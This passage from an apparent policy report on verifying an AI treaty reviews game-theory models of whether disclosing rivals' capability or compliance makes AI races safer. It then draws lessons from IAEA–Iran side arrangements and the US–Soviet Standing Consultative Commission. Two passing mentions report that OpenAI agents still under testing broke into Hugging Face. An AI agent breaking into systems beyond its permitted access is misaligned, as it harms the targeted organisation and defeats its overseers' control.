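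Even METR's access at Anthropic would be too narrow for some of this work. The embedded team cannot see the models' architecture, but an inspector would need the code that defines the architecture to repeat part of A's training. Without that code, the inspector could not tell whether A had used the missing hours to run a declared training run for longer.

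## Whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race safer

Anthropic removed evidence from METR's November report because other developers might use the details to go faster. Even without such details, a rival may change its behaviour when it learns how far ahead or behind it is. A developer that learns it is far behind might give up the race, or it might skip its safety tests to catch up. Game theorists have modelled this choice, and their results depend heavily on what the news is about and how quickly rivals learn it.

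### Racing with and without information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to the others, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so at e = 1 a team finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

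Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions. In each, they look for an equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its own safety level alone. With two teams, the results are as follows (safety cannot exceed 1):

| What the teams know | Safety level in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | µ/2e |
| Only their own capability, c | c/(1 + e) |
| Both capabilities | For the leading team, its lead in capability divided by e |

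In the first line, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(2e).

Suppose that e = 1, µ = 2 and team A has a capability of 1.8. If A knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.9 and runs a 10 per cent risk of disaster. If both teams know that B has 1.6, A sees that its lead is only 0.2 and cuts its safety level to 0.2 to stay in front, which raises the risk to 80 per cent. If both know that B has 0.5, A takes full precautions, because B cannot catch up at any risk worth taking.

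Public knowledge therefore makes the race safer when the teams are far apart in capability and more dangerous when they are close. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the risk of disaster in this example is zero when nobody knows anything, 33 per cent with private knowledge and 42 per cent with public knowledge. Private knowledge is safer than public because a team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if that capability is low. Since the more capable team wins, the winner will have taken large risks only if both teams are weak. With public knowledge, the winner will also have taken them when both teams are strong, if they are close in capability.

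The order of the three risks can change. At e = ½ and µ = ½, they are 50, 78 and 67 per cent, so public knowledge is safer than private. The number of racers can also matter more than what they know. With five teams at e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is 60 per cent when nobody knows anything and about 67 per cent in the other two conditions.

The safest condition is one in which no company knows even its own capability, but an inspecting body could not create it, because it cannot make a company forget what it knows. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that developers were effectively in that condition, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That is much less true of companies that now test every new model. The practical choice is between private knowledge, where each company knows only its own capability, and public knowledge, where each also knows its rivals'. MIRI's proposed duty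 to share everything would put the two main powers in the public condition.

### When luck also matters

In this model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. Two states make the same choice between safety and speed, but the one with the higher score wins only with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

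where the lead is the difference between their scores. Emery-Xu and colleagues call m the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning at m = 1, 77 per cent at m = 6 and 98 per cent at m = 20.

Emery-Xu and colleagues agree with Armstrong and colleagues that private knowledge is never safer than complete ignorance. They also find that public knowledge can be the most dangerous condition, but only in decisive races between hostile states. With e = 0.9 and µ = 1.44, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is above 6, and safer when it is below 6. When luck matters more, cutting corners does less to improve a state's chances, and two states that know they are closely matched restore their precautions faster than two that are guessing at each other's progress.

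The added risk from openness in this example also disappears as m grows without limit. In that limit, the results converge on those of Armstrong and colleagues, whose formulas give a risk of about 49.5 per cent with or without openness.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures. Physicists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission around 1940, when estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and it became more willing to sacrifice safety for speed. If AI follows the same course, sharing information about capabilities would be safest early and most dangerous near the end, when governments would probably want it most.

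Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of information with other Cold War cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted of Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. The United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented this race. In the case of Sputnik, the first satellite, accurate information sped up a race. The launch revealed a narrow Soviet lead, and the United States rushed its own satellite into orbit within four months. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because they were chosen to fit. The missile race also shows the harm done by a false belief, which is a stronger argument for correcting errors than for publishing everything.

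A state that is far behind its rival may still use a risky technology before it has caught up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that such a state waits if the rivalry is moderate or the state is not very capable. They do not conclude the same about a capable state that is behind a bitter enemy.

### How long a faster pace can stay hidden

The states in these models have no agreement, so there are no violations to detect. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that might go slower because each expects the other to. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, slower than racing. While the leading firm's deployed AI is ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm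 with capability x whose rival has capability y earns profits proportional to exp(αx − βy), so its own progress raises its profits at rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

A firm keeps each new model internal for a time L before deploying it. The rival sees the model only at deployment, which is also when the model starts to earn money or create risk. Suppose both firms start level with safety research and promise to advance at speed g, and each will race permanently once it sees that the other has gone faster. If A cheats, it can race for a time L before B notices. By then A leads by L(1 − g), and B can never close the gap because A will not slow down again.

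Keeping the promise is worth

P = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

to each firm, where r is the rate at which it discounts future profits. If the risk of disaster is a constant h whenever AI is ahead of safety research, cheating is worth

B(L) = (1 − q) / (r − α + βg + h) + q / (r − α + β + h)

with q = exp(−(r − α + βg + h)L). This is a weighted average of two values. The first is what A would get by racing against a rival that never noticed, and the second is what it would get if the rival noticed at once. A longer delay lowers q and moves the average towards the first.

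With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = ½ and h = 0.75, these two values are 0.444 and 0.364. Keeping the promise is worth 0.400, so the length of the delay determines whether cheating pays:

| Delay L | A's lead when B notices | Value of cheating | Value of keeping the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.380 | 0.400 |
| 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.418 | 0.400 |

If time is measured in years, the short delay is about five weeks and the long one is six months, while cheating becomes worthwhile once the delay exceeds about 97 days. These numbers keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates for real companies. The longest safe delay also depends heavily on the risk of disaster. At h = 0.6 it is 0.09, or about a month, and at h = 0.9 it is 0.61, or more than seven months. Firms that take the danger less seriously therefore need much faster monitoring.

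Faster monitoring does not always affect whether firms can sustain the slower pace. With the other values unchanged, no equilibrium sustains it if h is below 0.5, however short the delay, while it can hold at any delay if h is 1 or more. Fudenberg and Koh also show that both firms racing is an equilibrium at every delay they consider, so quick detection can make restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

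Fudenberg and Koh therefore think that firms may gain from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. In the example, if the delay is 0.5, the promise fails and each firm gets 0.364 from racing. If the delay falls to 0.1, each can get 0.400, which is 10 per cent more. A commitment is necessary because a firm that could stop revealing its progress would do so just when it started to cheat. They suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could make the commitment real by tracking research inside the company.

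However, an evaluator inside A's offices deters only A from cheating. B's temptation to cheat depends on how soon A would notice, so both firms need an evaluator. The evaluators must also report quickly. METR spent 11 weeks studying the pace of Anthropic's research, and a study that long would take up most of the 97 days in the example. The assumption that hidden models are harmless until deployment is also optimistic, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested.

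### Waiting for the other side to stop

News that a rival has stopped can also reach a firm too slowly. In an earlier model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms advance until each decides to stop for good. Each learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay, and does not learn when it stopped. A firm that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still racing or the news has not yet arrived.

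If each firm sees immediately when its rival stops, neither goes beyond the point at which the growing risk outweighs the profit from going further alone. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. If the news travels slowly enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, because a firm that stops first may lose ground for a long time before its rival responds. If the news is quick but imperfect, firms always stop eventually. Under a further condition on profits, their average overshoot beyond the point at which risk outweighs the profit from going further alone shrinks as the delay gets shorter.

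Fudenberg and Koh find that faster news can prevent an early stop when firms are unsure whether their rivals are rational enough ever to stop. This can happen at an intermediate level of trust, because each firm would rather the other stop first and loses less by waiting when news arrives sooner. If the delay shortens further, an early stop becomes possible again. Moderately fast reporting could therefore be worse than either slow or very fast reporting, even if the reports reveal nothing about anyone's capability.

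### What people did in an experiment

In *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), an early paper on testing AI for dangerous abilities, Shevlane and colleagues warned that sharing test results between competitors could make them behave worse. Nobody appears to have tested this directly with AI companies. The models above show when the warning is likely to be right, but their results come from assumptions rather than observed behaviour.

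The closest experimental evidence comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). Participants raced in pairs for at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

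They had predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often at 90 per cent than at 60, and that players' general attitude to risk would influence their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns among 338 players and found that people chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had just done so. Players also chose it less often when ahead and more often when behind. The effect of position was weaker, and in the fullest analyses it was statistically significant only after allowing for each player's first choice.

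Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns after their planned tests had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. Every player could see what the opponent had done, so the experiment cannot show whether secrecy would have made them safer. The risk also fell on each player separately, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. Still, the players responded to unsafe conduct by acting unsafely themselves, much as the firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* threaten to do. The threat of this response deters cheating, but carrying it out can spread cheating once someone has started.

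### Disclosing compliance and disclosing capability

These results give some support to treating information about compliance differently from information about capability. In the models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu and their colleagues, B learns how strong A is but gets no assurance about A's conduct, because A has promised nothing. B mainly learns how much it could gain by cutting corners. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, B needs to know only whether A has kept to the agreed pace. In the case where delay matters, once B detects a departure, its best response is to race whatever it believes about A's hidden progress, so knowing A's exact capability would not strengthen the threat that deters A from cheating.

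No single model compares the two kinds of disclosure, however, and they are hard to separate completely. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the agreed pace determines each firm's capability, so if B learns that A has complied, B also learns exactly how capable A is. B learns less from a report that A has kept to a cap on computing, since A may get more capability than B from the same number of operations. But if B learns that A has broken the cap, B always learns something about A's strength too, and may respond to that as much as to the broken promise.

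The results on delay favour telling every party about compliance promptly, at least where the danger is serious enough for restraint to be possible but not so serious that restraint would hold anyway. The best rule for sharing information about capability depends on the race. Prompt disclosure to all is safer when luck matters a great deal, as it may in early research, but disclosing only the findings is safer when hostile and closely matched rivals approach a decisive breakthrough. The United States and China might well be in that position when they sign an agreement, which counts against MIRI's rule. But the race models assume that nothing restrains either side, so this argument would be weaker if the agreement had stopped the race.

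The case for delaying disclosure is weak. Slower news of compliance helps only at intermediate levels of trust, where much faster news would work as well. An inspecting body might safely release capability figures once they were out of date, but the models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu and their colleagues cannot be used to test this because they hold capability fixed. The parties should not decide the timing themselves. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists reasons a firm might reveal its progress, such as signalling its strength or persuading cautious competitors to drop out, and neither is intended to make a race safer.

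In the case of the missing chip-hours, these results favour giving B and C the two yes-or-no answers promptly and keeping A's capacity secret. They also give another reason to hear A's explanation before calling the gap a violation. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race permanently after a single detected departure, and they never mistake a fault for cheating. If a harmless fault looked like a violation in one month out of a hundred, an agreement that threatened a permanent race in response would have a 55 per cent chance of lasting five years.

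The time allowed for A's answer adds to the delay L. With a monthly count and five days for an explanation, A could be up to 35 days into a hidden run before B was sure of it. With a daily count and a 48-hour deadline, the maximum falls to about three days, which would leave A very little time to build a lead.

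## Whether informal understandings about data hold

Negotiators could write a 48-hour deadline for A's answer into a public treaty. They often leave more awkward details, such as who takes a sample or who keeps a memory card, to side documents that few people see. Iran and the IAEA agreed such terms in 2015 and again in 2021. The United States and the Soviet Union took complaints about each other's conduct to a commission that met in private.

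### The Parchin arrangement

On 14 July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Hours before they announced the deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran and the IAEA signed a "roadmap" for resolving questions about whether Iran had once worked on a bomb. According to the Washington Institute, the roadmap contained two confidential agreements. One dealt with those questions, and the other with Parchin, a military complex where the agency suspected Iran of testing high explosives for nuclear weapons. The agency had to issue its final assessment by 15 December.

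Members of Congress demanded the text because a new law, the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, required them to review the deal. Senator Bob Corker, who had helped negotiate the law, said at a hearing on 5 August that Congress was supposed to get every agreement, "including the side agreements". The hearing record, the Senate Banking Committee's *The Implications of Sanctions Relief Under the Iran Agreement* (2016), shows he was worried that the deal depended on the IAEA's inspections, but senators could not find out whether IAEA staff would enter Parchin and take samples themselves. The Jordan Times reported that opponents of the deal feared the agency would rely on Iranians for soil samples and pictures.

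Wendy Sherman, the chief American negotiator, replied that the government could not hand over documents it did not have. During the talks the IAEA had gone over the technical details with American experts, and she had seen provisional versions of the documents but not the final ones. She offered to tell senators what she knew in a classified briefing that afternoon. She also pointed out that the agency has confidential arrangements with the United States that it does not show to anyone else.

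Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's Director General, met senators the same day and refused to show them the text. He said he was legally obliged to protect safeguards information (Amano, *IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano’s Statement to Media After Meeting U.S. Senators*, 2015). He also argued that countries would stop sharing information with him if he broke his word (*Access to IAEA Agreements With Iran Gets Controversial*, 2015). Corker said the meeting left him "far less assured" (RFE/RL, *Iran Nuclear Watchdog's Visit Doesn't Reassure U.S. Senators*, 2015). Two weeks later the Associated Press published a report on the Parchin terms. Amano denied that he had given Iran responsibility for the inspection, and said he owed other states the same secrecy under "hundreds of such arrangements" (Amano, *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on AP Report on Parchin*, 2015).

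Amano had a good argument against publication, since the United States itself benefited from the confidentiality rule. But the agency had already shown Iran's provisional terms to the United States when it wanted to discuss them with American experts. Unless Iran had consented, that broke the rule. Either way, the senators had to judge the final terms from a second-hand account of earlier versions.

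The arrangement worked better than its critics expected. Iranian technicians took the samples at Parchin in September 2015, but Amano told the Board that the agency had monitored the process and could vouch for the samples. In December the agency reported that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003, and that the evidence from Parchin did not support Iran's account of the building. It also complained that Iran's earlier alterations to the site had seriously weakened the inspection. An AI inspectorate could avoid much of this kind of dispute by publishing its standard methods for sampling and copying logs, and keeping only the details of each site secret.

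### The recordings Iran kept

The United States left the JCPOA in 2018 and restored its sanctions. In response, Iran's parliament passed a law in December 2020 that required the government to stop inspections beyond its basic safeguards duties. Iran set 23 February 2021 as the date for stopping them. On 21 February, Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, reached a "temporary bilateral technical understanding" in Tehran. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) outlines it. The agency would continue its "necessary" monitoring for up to three months, as set out in a technical annex.

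The important terms were in the annex, which the parties did not publish, according to the Arms Control Association. Iran's atomic energy organisation made the main term public. The IAEA's cameras would go on recording, and Iran would keep the footage. Iran would hand it over if the United States lifted its sanctions, and otherwise it "will be deleted forever", in the words quoted by USIP's *Iran, Nuclear Watchdog Reach Deal on Monitoring*.

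These terms let Iran's government obey the law without destroying the evidence. Their weakness was that Iran would release the recordings only if American sanctions were lifted. Only the United States could lift them, and it was not a party to the understanding. The IAEA might therefore never see the recordings, even if both it and Iran kept every promise.

The three months ended on 22 May 2021. Hardline lawmakers called for Iran to delete the footage, and the speaker of parliament said the agency no longer had any right to it, according to another USIP account. On 24 May Iran extended the arrangement for a month. Its Supreme National Security Council said it would keep the recordings for that month to give diplomacy another chance, as Iran Watch's *Iranian Envoy Informs IAEA about Tehran's One-Month Extension of Agreement* reports. The extension ran out on 24 June, and Iran neither renewed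 the terms nor formally ended them. Grossi told the Board that Iran had not answered his questions about the arrangement's status, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Avoids IAEA Censure*.

That same month, apparent sabotage damaged a workshop at Karaj that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It destroyed one of the agency's four cameras there, and Iran removed all four. The footage from the destroyed camera was missing, according to a confidential IAEA report described by Euronews (2021).

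On 12 September Grossi and Mohammad Eslami, the new head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, agreed new terms. Inspectors could service "the identified equipment" and replace its storage media, which would stay in Iran under both sides' seals. Inspectors serviced equipment elsewhere between 20 and 22 September, but Iran turned them away from Karaj on the 26th. In that day's edition of the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), Grossi called the refusal contrary to the agreed terms. Iran's ambassador, Kazem Gharibabadi, replied that the two sides had chosen the word "identified" to exclude Karaj, which was under investigation, as Euronews (2021) reported. The two sides had been able to agree on the word because each could read it differently, and no court or panel had the power to decide between their readings.

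In December Iran accepted new cameras at Karaj but kept the recordings from the old ones. Grossi hoped the new cameras would help the agency "put the story back together", according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*. Iran then moved the machines out of Karaj. Crisis Group noted that Iran's envoy repeated that the agency would not get the memory cards until Iran resumed implementing the JCPOA.

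The IAEA's Board censured Iran in June 2022, and Iran retaliated by having the remaining JCPOA equipment removed, including 27 cameras. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) explains that the recordings were meant to preserve "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record from which inspectors can work out what happened while they were away. The losses at Karaj had already ruled out a full record of centrifuge parts, but the agency thought it might still check Iran's declarations against the remaining footage if the cameras were back within three to four weeks.

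They were not. In 2023 Iran let the agency reinstall about ten devices at Natanz and some cameras at a workshop in Isfahan, but the footage would again stay in Iran until the parties agreed on the JCPOA, according to an Iranian spokesman cited by the Financial Tribune. By then the agency also had to establish how many centrifuge parts Iran had made in the meantime, which the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Begins to Reinstall Cameras in Iran* describes as setting a baseline. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concluded that the agency could never restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows, or how much heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, Iran had made and held.

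As far as the public record shows, Iran never handed over the recordings. Some may no longer exist. In June 2022 inspectors stored the cameras and data from a Tehran research centre and two Isfahan workshops on site under seal. In June 2025 air attacks hit a building at the Tehran centre and a centrifuge workshop in Isfahan. In its account of the damage, the agency does not say what became of the recordings.

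### Complaints in a closed room

The United States and the Soviet Union had a longer-lived private arrangement. Their 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each side's missile defences, and its Article XIII created a Standing Consultative Commission to discuss doubts about compliance. Delegates met in Geneva at least twice a year. Under rules the two governments adopted in 1973, the commission could publish its proceedings only if both sides' commissioners agreed.

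The commission settled a dispute over the SA-5, a Soviet air-defence system. In 1973 and 1974 the United States observed an SA-5 radar tracking long-range missiles during test flights. The treaty banned testing air-defence equipment this way, because such tests could help turn it into a hidden missile defence. American delegates raised the matter in Geneva. The Soviets denied any violation, but the activity soon stopped. In 1978 the two governments agreed on a fuller definition of the tests the treaty banned.

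The commission failed to resolve a dispute over a second radar. In 1983 American satellites detected a very large one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, although the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. Soviet delegates said it was for tracking objects in space. The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of a violation in January 1984, but Moscow did not agree to dismantle the radar until September 1989. A month later the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it had broken the treaty.

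Privacy probably helped in the SA-5 case because the Soviet Union could stop using a radar in that way without explaining itself to anyone, whereas it could not demolish the huge building at Krasnoyarsk unnoticed. In both cases, the United States could see for itself whether the Soviet Union had fixed the problem. B could rarely do that with A's chips, so a private commission for AI would need inspectors to confirm that A had stopped whatever B complained about.

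A commission is also useless if one side stays away. New START had a similar body, which last met in October 2021. Russia postponed a session planned for November 2022 and suspended the treaty about three months later.

### What belongs in the treaty

Informal terms can be ready in days. In February 2021, Grossi had two days left when he reached an understanding with Iran that kept the cameras running. A formal change to the JCPOA would have needed the consent of governments that were barely dealing with each other. Informal terms also let a government give way without admitting it. Iran's leaders told parliament that the understanding complied with its law, and told the agency that the cameras would keep running.

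A government can retaliate by withdrawing what it has granted informally. When Iran removed the 27 JCPOA cameras in June 2022, it left in place about 40 others that its safeguards agreement covered, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of cameras watched different things, but it suggests that the legal duty gave the 40 some protection. That duty did not stop Iran from suspending cooperation after the 2025 attacks. By June 2026 the agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was, as the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) reported.

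An AI treaty could therefore fix a few points and leave the rest to side terms. The treaty should contain the duty to record and to preserve the recordings, because everything else depends on it. It should also set the default if a side arrangement lapses. In 2021 Iran's stated default was deletion, which put pressure on the agency at every deadline. If the default were continued storage under both seals, a lapse would harm the inspectors much less. The treaty should also name a panel that can interpret a disputed word within days. Service visits, equipment lists and the handling of particular rooms can go in an unpublished annex, provided that every government relying on the inspections can read it. A would have to accept that B could read the annex, so it should describe procedures and leave out capacities.

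### Informal terms proposed for AI

Few people have proposed informal terms for AI data, and the existing proposals mostly concern warnings and testing methods.

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) makes the fullest case for parallel national checks. Sheehan thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now, so each country should test its own systems for its own reasons. The two would share selected information about new threats and ways to detect dangerous capabilities. They would have to choose carefully which methods to share, because learning to test for a capability can be close to learning to build it. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable.

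Under this plan, B would see none of A's test results. It would judge A by the quality of the conversation, since officials who have thought hard about a risk can usually show it. Sheehan acknowledges that a good conversation does not guarantee action. B might learn from it that A's engineers understood a danger, but not whether they had used the missing chip-hours for a secret run.

The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed quiet notification through an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns, much like the incident channel the two governments announced later that month. It also proposed that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face break-in and take questions. It cited a looser American idea, reported by Reuters, that AI companies in both countries would "police themselves" and share information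 to prevent cyberattacks. The Center considered self-policing inadequate after the summer's incidents.

Unpublished protocols for AI exist within the United States. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an executive order of June 2026 under which developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. Agencies then test the model's cyber abilities against a benchmark, which is classified because a public threshold could reveal what the government knows about attack and defence. American officials would face the same problem if they wanted to warn China about a model, since explaining their concern might reveal the threshold. In a domestic dispute like the one in 2015, members of Congress and others have demanded that the administration publish its framework for these reviews, and some have sued for it, according to the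 Center for American Progress.

Asia Society also gives a reason to write down even modest understandings. American and Chinese officials held a first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society says this was mainly because the channel was staffed by generalists from agencies that had neither technical capacity nor authority over advanced models. It expects any lasting arrangement to combine technical exchanges, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures.

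None of these three proposals specifies who would store inspection data, how long they would keep it or who could read it. The Iranian case shows how much those terms would matter. Suppose A agrees to store the readings from its monitoring devices and to release them when B lifts its export controls on chips. Access to A's records would then depend on a trade dispute, and B's legislature could block their release by keeping the controls. Sheehan warns against this kind of exchange because he doubts that safety measures offered as a concession would be sincere.

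A pause in recording would also do more damage than it did in Iran. The IAEA thought it could tolerate a gap of three to four weeks in its record of centrifuge production. A's 10,000 chips could complete a banned run in about 69 hours, so they could complete seven such runs in a three-week gap. Any informal terms would have to keep the devices recording while the two sides argued over who could read the results.
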